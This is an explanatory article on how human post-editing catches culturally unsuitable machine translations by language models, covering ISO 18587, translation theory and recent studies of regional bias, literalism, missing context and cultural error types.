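# Human post-editing of machine translation as a check on culturally wrong output from language models

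## What post-editing is and what makes a translation culturally wrong

Post-editing is checking a machine translation against its source text and correcting it. Post-editors are usually professional translators. The practice goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when institutions such as the European Commission began running documents through translation software. For most of its history, the software made so many grammatical mistakes that post-editors spent much of their time correcting them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write correct sentences in many languages. But their translations can still contain cultural errors, where the wording is grammatical but misleads, offends or puzzles the intended readers because of what they know, expect or consider proper.

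*More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes an essay by the translator Victoria Livingstone, who some years ago worked with a colleague to translate a televised American notice about water pollution into Spanish. The notice opened with the words "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", over a picture of thousands of swirling yellow ducks. The colleague, a native speaker from Mexico City, pointed out that the rubber duckie is an iconic toy in the United States, and she found a literal *patito de hule* a bizarre basis for an analogy. As Livingstone remembers it, they settled on *juguetes*, "toys". When Livingstone gave the English sentence to ChatGPT for the essay, it returned a correct Spanish sentence about *patitos de hule*.

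The same essay describes an older kind of machine error. Google Translate once turned "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan, into *asma de la cadera*, asthma of the hip joint. ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly, even without the rest of the brochure. One prompt per phrase is weak evidence of how often a model fails, and the verdict on the ducks depends on how the translation sounded to one colleague. Still, the two examples are different kinds of mistake, and better language skills had fixed only the asthma error.

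### From source text to published text

A commercial translation starts with a client, who supplies the source text and, ideally, specifications such as who will read the translation, what it is for, which terms to keep, and how formal it should be. The translation company should then decide whether the text suits machine translation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) requires this decision in ISO 18587, its standard for post-editing. If the text is suitable, the company runs it through a machine translation system. Older systems generally took only the source text, but a language model also accepts instructions, so the company can describe the readers to it. Software usually divides the text into segments, most of them single sentences, and shows each one beside its machine translation.

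The post-editor now has to understand the source sentence and the machine's proposal, find any errors, work out how to fix them and make the change, according to O'Brien (2022) in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*. The next step is verification, which ISO defines as the project manager's confirmation that the work meets its specifications. A manager can confirm this without reading the translation as a Mexican viewer would. If the specifications don't mention the audience, nobody after the post-editor is responsible for noticing the ducks. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), who work at the translation company Welocalize, write in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* that clients commonly include a separate review in their contracts, although ISO 18587 does not fix how many linguists should see a text.

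Translating from scratch involves two texts, the source and the translation. Post-editing adds a third, the machine's draft, and the post-editor has to decide at every segment whether to accept a wording that someone translating from scratch might never have considered. O'Brien regards post-editing as fundamentally a revision task, and revision in the translation trade means comparing a finished translation, normally a human one, with its source. Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, sides instead with researchers who class it as a kind of translation, on the grounds that machine output is only a set of suggestions and the translator alone is responsible for the final text. The classification matters because a reviser tends to ask whether the sentence on the screen is acceptable, while a translator asks what sentence these readers need, so a reviser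 is more likely to let *patitos de hule* through.

An editor can also read the translation without the source. ISO (2015) calls this step "review" and lists it after revision in ISO 17100, its general standard for translation services. EditFast's *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services*, an editing firm's web page, quotes the definition of review as a "monolingual examination" of the text for its suitability for the agreed purpose. This helps with cultural errors because the editor reads as the public will and notices odd phrases. But the editor cannot tell whether the machine introduced an oddity or the author intended it, and will miss a smooth sentence that differs in meaning from the source. ISO (2019) observes in its vocabulary of the field that practitioners use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably, so buyers should ask which service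 they are getting.

### Light and full post-editing, and ISO 18587

ISO distinguishes two levels of post-editing by their intended result. Full post-editing should yield "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation", while light post-editing aims for a "merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match a human translator. The 2017 standard's requirements apply to full post-editing by a human, and light post-editing appears only in an informative annex.

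The usual rules for both levels cover culture, but only narrowly. O'Brien reprints the guidelines of TAUS, an industry association, which tell post-editors at either level to edit any "offensive, inappropriate or culturally unacceptable content". ISO's equivalent, in Nunziatini and Marg's comparison, is "any inappropriate content". Light post-editing otherwise leaves purely stylistic matters alone. The sentence about rubber ducks is accurate and inoffensive, so a post-editor who followed the light rules strictly would probably leave the ducks in. Full post-editing under ISO 18587 also requires that the text suit its audience and purpose, which gives the post-editor a reason to take them out.

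Few people who have tried to apply the division into levels defend it. O'Brien asks what an "essential" correction is, how anyone would measure "merely comprehensible", and why the definition of full post-editing assumes that human translation is always good. Rico Pérez traces the two levels to a time when manufacturers used machine translation mainly for large volumes of technical documentation. She argues that they no longer fit because translators cannot separate essential changes from preferential ones and drift into full post-editing anyway. At Welocalize, Nunziatini and Marg kept the labels to start discussions with clients, but agreed with each client on which error types were acceptable and which were not. Such a list seems better than the levels for handling cultural errors, since a client can name them explicitly.

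ISO 18587 requires post-editors to be competent in translation, the two languages and their text types, research, the cultures concerned, technical tools and the subject matter. They can qualify with a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time professional experience, or five years of such experience without a degree. The standard accepts this training and experience as evidence of cultural competence, though neither measures it directly.

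ISO is revising the standard because translation technology has changed. In 2017 ISO wrote in the introduction that no system produced output equal to human translation, and nobody was then translating with large language models. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article from the ISO committee of the translation companies' association ATC, dates the start of the revision to October 2023. He reports that the project group wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to include language models, but believed that ISO's rules forbade a change of title. DIN (2026), the German standards body, nonetheless published the draft under a new title, *Post-editing of non-human translation output*, on 11 September 2026 and took comments until 11 November. The 2017 edition therefore remains current in December 2026.

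Parts of the draft are relevant to cultural errors. Its table of contents lists a separate revision step between post-editing and delivery, which the 2017 contents lack, and an annex of questions for deciding whether a text suits the process. According to Crossley, the revisers also want to give more weight to the customer's requirements and to risk assessment. The scope on BSI's *BS ISO 18587*, the British consultation page, covers "human post-editing", while the 2017 scope covers "full, human post-editing". If the final text requires the revision step, a second bilingual reader will see each translation before it is delivered.

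### Fluency, faithfulness and fitness

A translation is *fluent* if it reads as correct and natural in its own language. It is *faithful* if it conveys what the source conveys. It is *fit* if it suits its readers and its purpose. O'Brien lists the aims that ISO 18587 sets for post-editing, and they include all three: comprehensible output, content that corresponds to the source, and suitability for the audience and purpose.

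A translation can have some of these three properties without the others. "The house had no flowing water", one of O'Brien's examples of machine error, is clear enough but not fluent, because English speakers say "running water". *Asma de la cadera* is grammatical Spanish but unfaithful. The Spanish sentence about rubber ducks is fluent and faithful, but Livingstone's colleague found it unfit. Her remedy, *juguetes*, doesn't mention ducks, though thousands of them swirl on the screen. Making a translation fitter can make it less faithful, and no rule of grammar settles how much faithfulness to give up.

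The border between those two is not always sharp. Livingstone borrows an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, who had to translate the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" The English "Are you tired?" leaves out the gender of a character, which the French wording reveals. It also loses the informal pronoun, which marks a change in the relationship because the characters had spoken more formally earlier in the text. The pronoun is a matter of register, the level of formality and closeness that wording expresses. A critic who counts the relationship as part of the meaning will call the English question unfaithful, while another may say that it is faithful but serves the novel badly.

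Whether a translation is suitable can depend on facts that appear in neither the source text nor the translation. One client of Nunziatini and Marg wanted its help pages to address customers formally, in keeping with the brand. The machine had produced "Si lo deseas, cambia el tamaño", which uses the familiar form of "you", and post-editors changed it to "Si lo desea, cambie el tamaño". The draft was accurate, idiomatic Spanish that plenty of companies would have preferred, and it was wrong only because this client had asked for formal address.

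The industry also calls translations "fit for purpose", usually to argue that a rough text is good enough. Rico Pérez uses the phrase this way, for a quality threshold that depends on how the text will be used, so a short-lived text may be published with flaws. The same idea can also require a higher standard, since a pollution notice with flawless grammar is not fit for purpose if it leaves viewers wondering about the ducks.

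### Equivalence, purpose and the right to stay foreign

Translation scholars argued about fitness long before machines could write well. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964), Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, distinguished two aims. Formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the source. Dynamic equivalence tries to give the new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. When Paul tells the Christians of Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss, a formal translation keeps the kiss and perhaps explains the custom in a footnote. Nida cited with approval a modern English version that has "a hearty handshake all around" instead. The literal ducks fail by this standard because they puzzle Mexican viewers, while American viewers recognize a familiar toy. *Juguetes* succeeds only partly, because it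 removes the puzzle without supplying an equally familiar object. The standing objection to Nida is that nobody can observe how the first readers of an ancient text responded, and "the same response" is hard to define even with living readers.

Hans Vermeer, a German theorist, judged a translation by its purpose rather than by the reader's response. He called this purpose the *skopos*, from the Greek word for an aim. His 1984 book with Katharina Reiss ranks purpose first, coherence for the people who receive the text second, and fidelity to the source last. One source text can thus have several correct translations. A contract needs one version for the party who will sign it and may need another for a law student studying how the original builds its clauses. Critics replied that a purpose could then justify almost any distortion. Christiane Nord, who accepted most of the theory, added a duty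 of loyalty, under which the translator may not make the author appear to intend something contrary to their actual intention. Post-editors need this limit too, and should not soften a safety warning just because a client wants a friendlier text.

Juliane House asked when adaptation is appropriate. She separates *overt* translations, which present themselves as translations of something that belongs to another community, such as a historic political speech, from *covert* ones, which function like originals, such as a tourist brochure or a letter to shareholders. A covert translation needs a "cultural filter", which means that the translator reads the source text as the new readers would and adjusts it to their conventions. House wanted the filter to rest on research into how the two communities write and speak, and warned against adjustments made on a hunch. The pollution notice calls for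 a covert translation, so the colleague was right to apply a filter. Whether she applied the right one is a factual question about viewers, and one native speaker's reaction is weak evidence about that.

Lawrence Venuti rejected the assumption that a translation should feel native. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he argued that British and American publishers and reviewers reward translations that read as if they had been written in English. He called this habit domestication, and argued that it hides the translator's work and makes foreign cultures resemble the reader's own. Nida's dynamic equivalence was one of his targets. Venuti preferred foreignisation, which lets readers notice that the text comes from another culture. On this view, a post-editor who replaces every unfamiliar dish and festival in a Mexican novel with an American one does damage even if readers are pleased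 with the result.

Venuti's argument is strong for literature but weak for a notice about people's water that they will read for thirty seconds. It also depends on the direction of translation. Venuti was defending foreign writing against a dominant English-language culture. Keeping a reference to an American toy in a Spanish text does not resist that dominance and may even extend it.

These writers often disagree about culture-specific items, which are words or phrases for something that belongs to one culture and has no ready equivalent in another, such as a dish, a holiday or an institution. Javier Franco Aixelá, whose 1996 essay *Culture-Specific Items in Translation* is a standard reference, defined such items by the problem they cause between two particular cultures. The thing may be missing from the readers' world, or it may exist there with a different standing. The rubber duck is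 an example of the second kind. Spanish has a name for it, but the toy may not have the place it holds in American childhood. A reader from outside the United States commented under languagehat's post that they knew "rubber duckie" only from allusions to Ernie, the *Sesame Street* character. A word that is opaque between one pair of cultures can be harmless between another, so a dictionary can't mark it as culture-specific once and for all.

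Whether a translation is culturally wrong always depends on its readers and purpose. If the notice was for Spanish speakers who had grown up in the United States, many would have known the duck from childhood, and *patitos de hule* might have worked well. In subtitles for a Mexican class on American advertising, replacing the literal version with *juguetes* would be an error. Once the readers and purpose are specified, whether a phrase puzzles or offends those readers is a question of fact rather than taste, and the translator can ask them. A post-editor therefore needs to know who the readers are and what the text is for, as well as having the source text and the draft.

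## Why language models produce fluent translations that do not suit their readers

A language model needs the same information as a post-editor but often doesn't get it. Training can also leave the model with habits that produce correct sentences for the wrong readers. These habits can come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, or from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show it examples of tasks with good answers. For translation, those examples are source texts paired with finished translations.

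### Literal translations in the training examples

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Literalism* that language models often translate unnaturally, even though pretraining includes so much ordinary Chinese and English that they ought to write both naturally. The models produced translationese, which is wording that follows the source so closely that it is recognizable as a translation. For instance, the German *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* was translated as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life".

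In one study, five models translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three expert translators marked every overly literal stretch. A translation counted as seriously unnatural if the marked stretches, averaged over the three translators, made up more than a fifth of its length. OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in 43 percent of its Chinese translations and 50 percent of its English ones.

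When the researchers asked GPT-4 to polish its own drafts, the failures fell to 25 percent in Chinese and 42 percent in English. Adding style requirements to the original request was less reliable, with failures at 35 percent in Chinese and 53 percent in English. Li and colleagues inferred that the model could write natural prose, but that a request to translate led it to match the source phrase by phrase. To see whether fine-tuning was the reason, they gave the same translators 500 examples from the data behind ALMA, a family of translation models. More than a fifth of the text was overly literal in 40.4 percent of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2 percent of the German–English ones.

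To test whether literal training examples cause literal output, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models in three ways: on the original translations, on fresh translations by GPT-4, and on the originals after GPT-4 had polished them. The translators ranked the results for only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the version trained on polished examples best on average. In Chinese, its average rank was 1.4, against 2.3 for the originals and 2.2 for the fresh translations. The English ranks were 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0. If the gain had come simply from imitating a stronger model, the fresh translations should have helped as much.

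Discarding bad examples also worked. The researchers used a language model to score how improbable each example's wording was. Dropping the most improbable fifth made the output more natural and raised an automatic estimate of its quality. Dropping up to two fifths still made it more natural, but heavier cuts reduced both naturalness and estimated quality.

This is good evidence about small models trained on this kind of data, but weaker evidence about current commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their fine-tuning examples. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and it counted awkward phrasing rather than cultural errors. A model that stays close to the source would probably keep Livingstone's rubber ducks, but the study did not test for that kind of error.

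### Too much English, and too much of the larger variety

English dominates the text used to pretrain language models. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, argue that models therefore lean towards English ways of conducting a conversation. This is plausible, but the effect of English is hard to separate from other causes. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) measured how natural models' vocabulary and grammar were in English, French and Chinese, and improved both by training the models to prefer more natural text. This shows that training can change a model's style, but it does not prove that English caused the original fault.

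Languages with two national standards offer a cleaner test, because researchers can count which standard a model uses. Mainland China uses Simplified characters and Taiwan uses Traditional ones, but they also have different words for some things. A computer mouse is *shubiao* on the mainland and *huashu* in Taiwan, so converting *shubiao* to Traditional characters still leaves the mainland word. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in the two places, and asked for each name 15 times. When asked in Traditional Chinese, the average model gave the mainland word at least three times for 37.5 of the 110 terms. When asked in Simplified Chinese, it gave the Taiwanese word that often for only 4.4 terms.

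GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed to identify the item about equally often in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but in Traditional Chinese they more often recognised it and gave its mainland name, so ignorance of the items does not explain the gap. Developers keep their training data private, so Lyu and colleagues counted words in nine public collections of text instead. The models tended to get a term wrong when its mainland form was relatively common, even in collections of Traditional Chinese. This is a correlation, and the task was naming rather than translation. The amount of text also cannot explain every regional preference, since most of the same models favoured Taiwanese names when asked to choose a job candidate from a list.

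Language models similarly tend to favour Brazilian over European Portuguese. In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) held 74 everyday conversations with 20 models, using questions that gave no hint of the speaker's country. Another large language model scored each answer from 0 for fully Brazilian to 100 for fully European Portuguese, and its scores agreed well with those of two language experts. Eighteen of the 20 models averaged below 50. Gervásio, a Llama model fine-tuned for Portugal, scored only 12.7 in its smaller version and 22.8 in its larger one. AMALIA, whose developers had also aimed at Portugal in pretraining, scored 91.2. Fine-tuning alone evidently did not undo what Gervásio had learned from the bulk of its training text. A reader in Lisbon may therefore see a bus called *ônibus* instead of *autocarro*, which is understandable but plainly meant for Brazilians.

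### Facts that the source leaves out

Some translations go wrong because the target language requires information that the source doesn't state. Hahn's example on languagehat, "T'es fatigué, toi?", loses its clues to gender and familiarity in English. Someone translating "Are you tired?" into French must choose between *fatigué* for a man and *fatiguée* for a woman, and between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*. A model that receives only the English sentence has to guess, and every guess is grammatical, so the post-editor sees no sign of a mistake.

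According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems translating from English into Japanese often choose the wrong level of formality, because English does not mark respect in its verbs as Japanese does. Japanese speakers also often leave out the subject of a sentence, and systems translating into English then supply the wrong "he" or "she".

Translating kinship terms can require even more information. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) lists five Hindi words for relatives whom English speakers call "uncle". A father's elder brother is *tau*, his younger brother is *chacha*, and a mother's brother is *mama*. The other two words are for the husbands of the father's and mother's sisters. In Korean, a man calls his elder brother *hyung*, while a woman calls hers *oppa*. A translator may therefore need to know who wrote an English sentence about "my older brother" to translate it properly.

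In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) measured how translations change when the model gets the missing fact. One test used English sentences whose translation depends on a person's gender, which is indicated only in the preceding sentence. Across eight languages, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B chose the right gender in 47.0 percent of cases when given the sentence alone, 67.5 percent with the surrounding paragraph, and 72.9 percent with an explicit instruction. The scoring sometimes rejected a correct translation because of an unrelated grammatical article, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

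Formality was easier to control. When the researchers told the same model to be formal or informal, 95.0 percent of the translations that showed a recognisable level of formality had the right one. The figure was 93.1 percent when the prompt described the social situation without naming a level, so the model could usually infer the right level from context. The 93.1 percent comes from a second attempt, in which a professional conference replaced one of the original "formal" situations, a public online forum where two people had just met. With the forum, only 7.4 percent of the German translations came out formal, against 89.8 percent of the Hindi ones. Merx and colleagues concluded that the model was following the customs of each language, since Germans address strangers online informally.

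### No word about audience, place or purpose

A bare request to translate leaves out most of what a client would tell a human translator. Tenzer and colleagues tested the effect of this omission with five emails in American English from an employee to a supervisor, on delicate matters such as refusing an invitation and asking for more time. They had GPT-4.5 translate each email into Japanese with three different prompts. With the plain prompt, the model kept the first names in the greetings and signatures and only added a polite suffix for the supervisor, although Japanese business etiquette calls for the family name. When the prompt specified that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, the model dropped the first names. When the prompt also included an explanation of Japanese business etiquette, the model began to use job titles.

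Fifty native speakers then rated how appropriate the emails sounded. The average was 5.52 out of 7 for the plain prompt, 5.72 when the prompt named the audience and 5.83 when it included the etiquette. Both additions raised the score, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Even the emails with first names scored well above the middle of the scale, so naming the audience improved translations that these readers already found tolerable.

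*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more mixed results. ChatGPT translated corporate philosophy statements from 33 Japanese companies into English, with and without a brief about the investors who would read them. One professional evaluator found fewer errors with the brief, and the average weighted error score fell from 1.04 to 0.70. The other evaluator scored the two versions almost the same, at 1.28 and 1.29. Eighteen English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, preferred the versions made with the brief, but the effect was small.

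In a much larger study, Merx and colleagues used language models to translate 504 English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a short brief on the setting and tone. Without a brief, "I am glad that you agree" became a stiff French sentence with *vous*. With a brief describing a sarcastic message between friends, it became "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." An LLM judge scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it suited the brief. Adding the brief raised the score by about 10 points on average for models with at least 12 billion parameters. The gain was largest in texts whose meaning depends heavily on tone. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average gain across languages was 16.5 points for conversation and 2.5 for how-to instructions.

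These scores warrant some caution because the judge's agreement with native speakers was strong in French but only moderate in Khmer and Ukrainian, with one native speaker per language. The translations made with a brief may also be less faithful to the source. When the researchers hid the brief from the judge and asked only about meaning, these translations scored 2.3 points lower in French and 3.4 lower in Khmer. Either the model had strayed from the source, or the judge had counted sensible adaptation as error.

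Translation software usually hands the model one segment at a time, and the obvious remedy is to show it the whole paragraph. The results for Gemma-3-27B suggest that this helps with facts but not with tone:

| What the model received | Correct gender (%) | Change in fit to audience and purpose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0 | baseline |
| The surrounding paragraph | 67.5 | −2.3 |
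| A brief that the model wrote from the paragraph | 60.7 | +6.5 |
| A brief from the researchers | 72.9 | +9.1 |

The paragraph contained the clue to a person's gender, so the model could use it directly. Tone also requires working out who is speaking to whom. Merx and colleagues read the reasoning of a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to draft a translation at once and then weigh single words, without considering the audience. Making a model write a brief first forces it to consider who is speaking to whom. Briefs that Gemma-4-31B wrote itself gave 80 percent of the benefit of the researchers' briefs. They helped less with gender, perhaps because a summary of setting and tone can easily omit whether the doctor was a woman.

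A brief improves translations of difficult texts but leaves many problems. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested translation among Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean with dialogue from film and television subtitles. For each line, a model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements covering meaning, tone and social fit. On roughly 1,100 difficult lines, seven models met an average of 36.4 percent of the requirements from the text alone. A description of the scene raised this to 40.3 percent, a structured brief to 49.0 percent, and notes on the two cultures to 51.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the checklists and graded the translations, so the exact percentages depend on how it judges politeness in the four languages.

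### Which errors better instructions can prevent

Repeating a request with the missing instruction added can show whether a model lacked the instruction or the ability to follow it. Ferreira and colleagues did this by asking for European Portuguese at the start of each conversation. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 49.2 to 98.0 on their scale, so it could already produce the variety and had lacked only the instruction. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 15.3 to 67.8. The weaker models often mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary and tended to drift back towards Brazilian Portuguese as the conversation went on, which a firmer prompt is unlikely to fix.

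Further training can improve a model's output in a particular variety of a language. When asked for European Portuguese, Qwen3-8B scored 32.7 and its successor, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 86.1. In *Tradutor*, Sousa, Almasian and colleagues (2025) built an open translation model specifically for European Portuguese that outscored earlier open systems on automatic tests.

Merx and colleagues found the same divide between languages. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, describing the situation generally helped more than stating the tone and purpose. If the brief said that two friends were talking, the model could infer how they would speak. In Javanese, the description alone gave 42 percent of the full brief's benefit, while the statement of tone and purpose gave 79 percent. The model apparently could not infer the right tone from the situation, so the brief had to state it. In a wider test of more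 than 50 languages, Gujarati and Zulu translations improved little even with full instructions. A careful brief may therefore improve a Zulu translation much less than a French one.

Small models can also fail because they cannot handle the instructions. When given a brief, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered in the wrong language or failed to translate at all in 45.5 percent of the Javanese cases, compared with 7.0 percent without one. Training it on a larger model's translations cut the figure to 4.0 percent.

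Livingstone's rubber ducks example could reflect either missing context in the prompt or missing knowledge in the model. By her account, she gave ChatGPT the phrase, and she does not mention describing the viewers or the picture. If a prompt that described both had still produced *patitos de hule*, the likelier explanation would be that the model did not know how people in Mexico see the toy. In the Hindi example, if the source never says whether the uncle is the father's brother or the mother's, more training cannot supply that fact, and the post-editor has to ask the client.

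## Cultural errors that remain when the grammar is right

Even with a good brief, some cultural errors reach the post-editor. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into seven types, based on work with CulT-Eval, a collection of 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations. Each sentence contains an idiom, a piece of slang or a culture-specific item. GPT-5 searched novels, folklore, film subtitles, news reports and official publicity for candidates, and trained annotators cut about 12,000 candidates to the final set. The annotators also marked the phrase that carries the cultural meaning and explained it in one sentence, so a judge can assess that phrase separately from the rest of the sentence, which may be faultless.

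### Seven types of error

An *omission* leaves the cultural phrase out. One CulT-Eval sentence is about a concert so popular that the speaker could only get *zhanpiao*, or standing-room tickets. An English version with only "tickets" loses the point that the speaker had to settle for standing room, and nobody reading only the English would know that anything was missing.

*Literalization* keeps the words of a phrase but loses its conventional meaning. When someone turns up just as people are talking about him, Chinese speakers say "mention Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", referring to a warlord who died in 220. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recommends translating this proverb as "speak of the devil". A literal translation leaves most English readers wondering who Cao Cao is.

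A *sense error* gives the phrase the wrong meaning. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a novel's narrator has been "hopeless beyond remedy" since childhood, according to his father. The last character of the Chinese idiom means "medicine", and the machine translation reads "I was raised without medicine, my mother said." The English is grammatical, but it loses the idiom's meaning and attributes the remark to the mother.

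*Neutralization* keeps the general idea and drops what is specific to the culture. An example is translating *kang*, a heated brick platform on which families in northern China sleep, as "bed". *Mis-substitution* replaces the item with a non-equivalent one from the readers' own culture. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a woman playing the *pipa*, a Chinese lute, is "picking at her banjo" in the English translation. Both instruments are plucked, but a banjo makes readers think of American folk music.

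A *pragmatic shift* changes the politeness of a message or the apparent relationship between the people in it. The Japanese emails in which GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name contain this error, because they conveyed the employee's request in the wrong register. *Over-interpretation* adds explanations, background or opinions that the source text does not contain. For example, a translation that added a remark about superstitious farmers to a text about Grain Rain, one of the 24 periods of the traditional Chinese calendar, would attribute an opinion to the author that the source does not express.

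A phrase can have several faults at once, but Han and colleagues give each failure only the first label that applies, in an order that runs from omission to over-interpretation. A count by type would understate the types near the end of the list. The labels also don't show whether a particular change was a mistake. Translating the rubber ducks as *juguetes* fits the definition of neutralization, but Livingstone's colleague chose the word deliberately.

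### Regional words and names

The seven types hardly cover words from the wrong country. If a text for Taiwan uses the mainland word for a computer mouse, the meaning and tone are right, and a reviewer from Beijing would probably accept it. The reviewer has to know the region as well as the language to catch such errors.

Names are difficult to translate because the right translation depends on what people in the country call the thing. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, give the example of a question about a film's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Koreans write the site's name as it sounds in English. The literal translation, *sseogeun tomato*, is grammatical Korean, but it means tomatoes that have gone bad. Copying the sound doesn't work for every name, because a book or film may have an established Korean title that resembles neither the sound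 nor the literal meaning of the English one.

Lee and colleagues had 13 systems, most from 2024 or early 2025, translate English questions containing names. Two annotators who were fluent in both languages and had lived in each country for at least five years checked 50 translations from every system. They found errors in 459 of the 650 translations, including 266 with a wrong name. The total overstates the difficulty of translating names because the annotators also marked 308 outputs as incorrect responses, a label that includes answering the question instead of translating it. Quality also varied widely between systems, with Grok 2 getting 29 of its 50 translations right and a small version of DeepSeek R1 getting none right.

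On a larger set of 5,082 questions, the researchers used software to check whether each translation contained an accepted Korean form of the name. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an accepted form in 48 percent of its translations. It scored 73 percent for musical works, 33 percent for films and 19 percent for book series. OpenAI's o1 did better on more famous names, producing an accepted form for 53 percent of those with the most Wikipedia page views and 32 percent of those with the fewest.

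These percentages are probably too low. In the sample of 650, the software rejected about three quarters of the translations, but the annotators found a wrong name in only 41 percent. The differences between kinds of name are more useful and suggest that post-editors should look up the titles of books and films even when the rest of the sentence reads well.

### Marketing emails in fifteen languages

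In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) used marketing emails to test a wider range of cultural phrases. The researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They had seven language models translate five English emails into 15 languages, including Swahili, Czech, Urdu and Korean. Each prompt named the language and the country but did not describe the readers any further.

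The emails, adapted from real campaigns, contain many phrases that are hard to translate. A cheese shop advertises its Valentine's Day gifts with the subject line "Will you brie mine?", a pun on "be mine". A deodorant brand offers a "scent-sational upgrade", and a seller of novelty mugs calls its new collection "the cat's pajamas", an old American expression for something excellent.

Five native speakers of each language, all living in the country concerned, read the translations as customers and scored each email from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant the translation would leave them confused, disappointed or offended. A 1 meant obvious errors that did not damage their view of the company, a 2 meant the company could send the email without embarrassment, and a 3 meant nearly perfect. They also rated 25 phrases that the researchers had picked in advance. The 75 raters gave 13,125 phrase ratings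 across seven models, including those that marked a phrase as left in English.

| Kind of phrase | Phrases tested | Example from the emails | Average rating (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | Labor Day | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | Koozies, foam sleeves that keep drinks cold | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | The icing on the cake | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | Will you brie mine? | 1.45 |

The averages exclude phrases that the models left in English. This happened most often with idioms, so the average of 1.65 overstates how well the models handled them.

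GPT-5 had the highest average score for whole emails (2.10), followed by a Claude Sonnet model (1.97) and Mistral Medium 3.1 (1.84), though the differences among these three could be due to chance. Cohere's small Aya Expanse 8B had the lowest (1.09). The average for all seven models was 1.68, so a typical translation fell between "imperfect but not terrible" and "mostly good with small issues".

Van Doren and colleagues conclude that a persistent gap remains between grammatical adequacy and cultural resonance. Their ratings support this only indirectly, because nobody rated grammar separately. The raters did score suitability for the audience, which averaged 2.02, higher than faithfulness to the original's style (1.90) or content (1.79). The differences between kinds of phrase are better evidence, because the same models, translating the same emails, did much better with holidays than with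 puns.

The study probably makes translation look harder than it usually is, because it used emails and phrases chosen for their cultural difficulty. It also included only four idioms and four puns, so one untranslatable pun could lower the average for its category. Differences between phrases accounted for more of the variation in ratings than differences in how strict the raters were.

The raters took part as customers, and the study did not require training in translation. That suited them to judging how an email comes across, but they were also fluent in English and may have recognised American references that would puzzle others in their country. They often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.44 for cultural concepts and 0.31 for puns. By a different statistic, their agreement was 0.41 for holidays and only 0.11 for idioms.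 Comparisons between languages are even less reliable, because five different people rated each language. Translations into Mandarin for Taiwan received the highest ratings, but the Taiwanese raters may have been more generous.

A good average for holidays can also hide a practical problem. The swimwear email uses Labor Day to mark the end of summer, as Americans do. Mexico celebrates Labour Day on 1 May, so even if the holiday's name is translated perfectly, a Mexican customer could wonder why the company places it in late summer. The post-editor would have to ask the client whether to change the occasion.

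### Names of rivers and turns of phrase in novels

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in fiction. They took 1,470 sentences from novels in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Anna Karenina*, and had a range of models and translation services translate them in 12 directions. GPT-5-nano then scored the results from 1 to 7 against the published translations.

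The researchers compared kinds of culture-specific item using only sentences that contained a single kind. For conveying the meaning intended in context, geographical and ecological items scored highest, averaging 5.03, followed by organisations and institutions (4.88), material objects (4.64) and social customs (4.58). What the researchers call language symbols, which include idioms, proverbs, allusions and wordplay, scored lowest, averaging 4.39. Scores for adapting the item to its new readers followed the same order, from 5.30 down to 4.73. The Yangtze River has one standard English name that a model can learn and reuse, whereas an idiom may need a different translation each time, depending on who says it and why.

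Social customs ranked near the bottom in the novels, although holidays were the easiest category in the marketing emails. This may be because Valentine's Day and New Year's Eve are familiar in many countries, while the social customs category also covers kinship, etiquette, taboos, religion and mythology.

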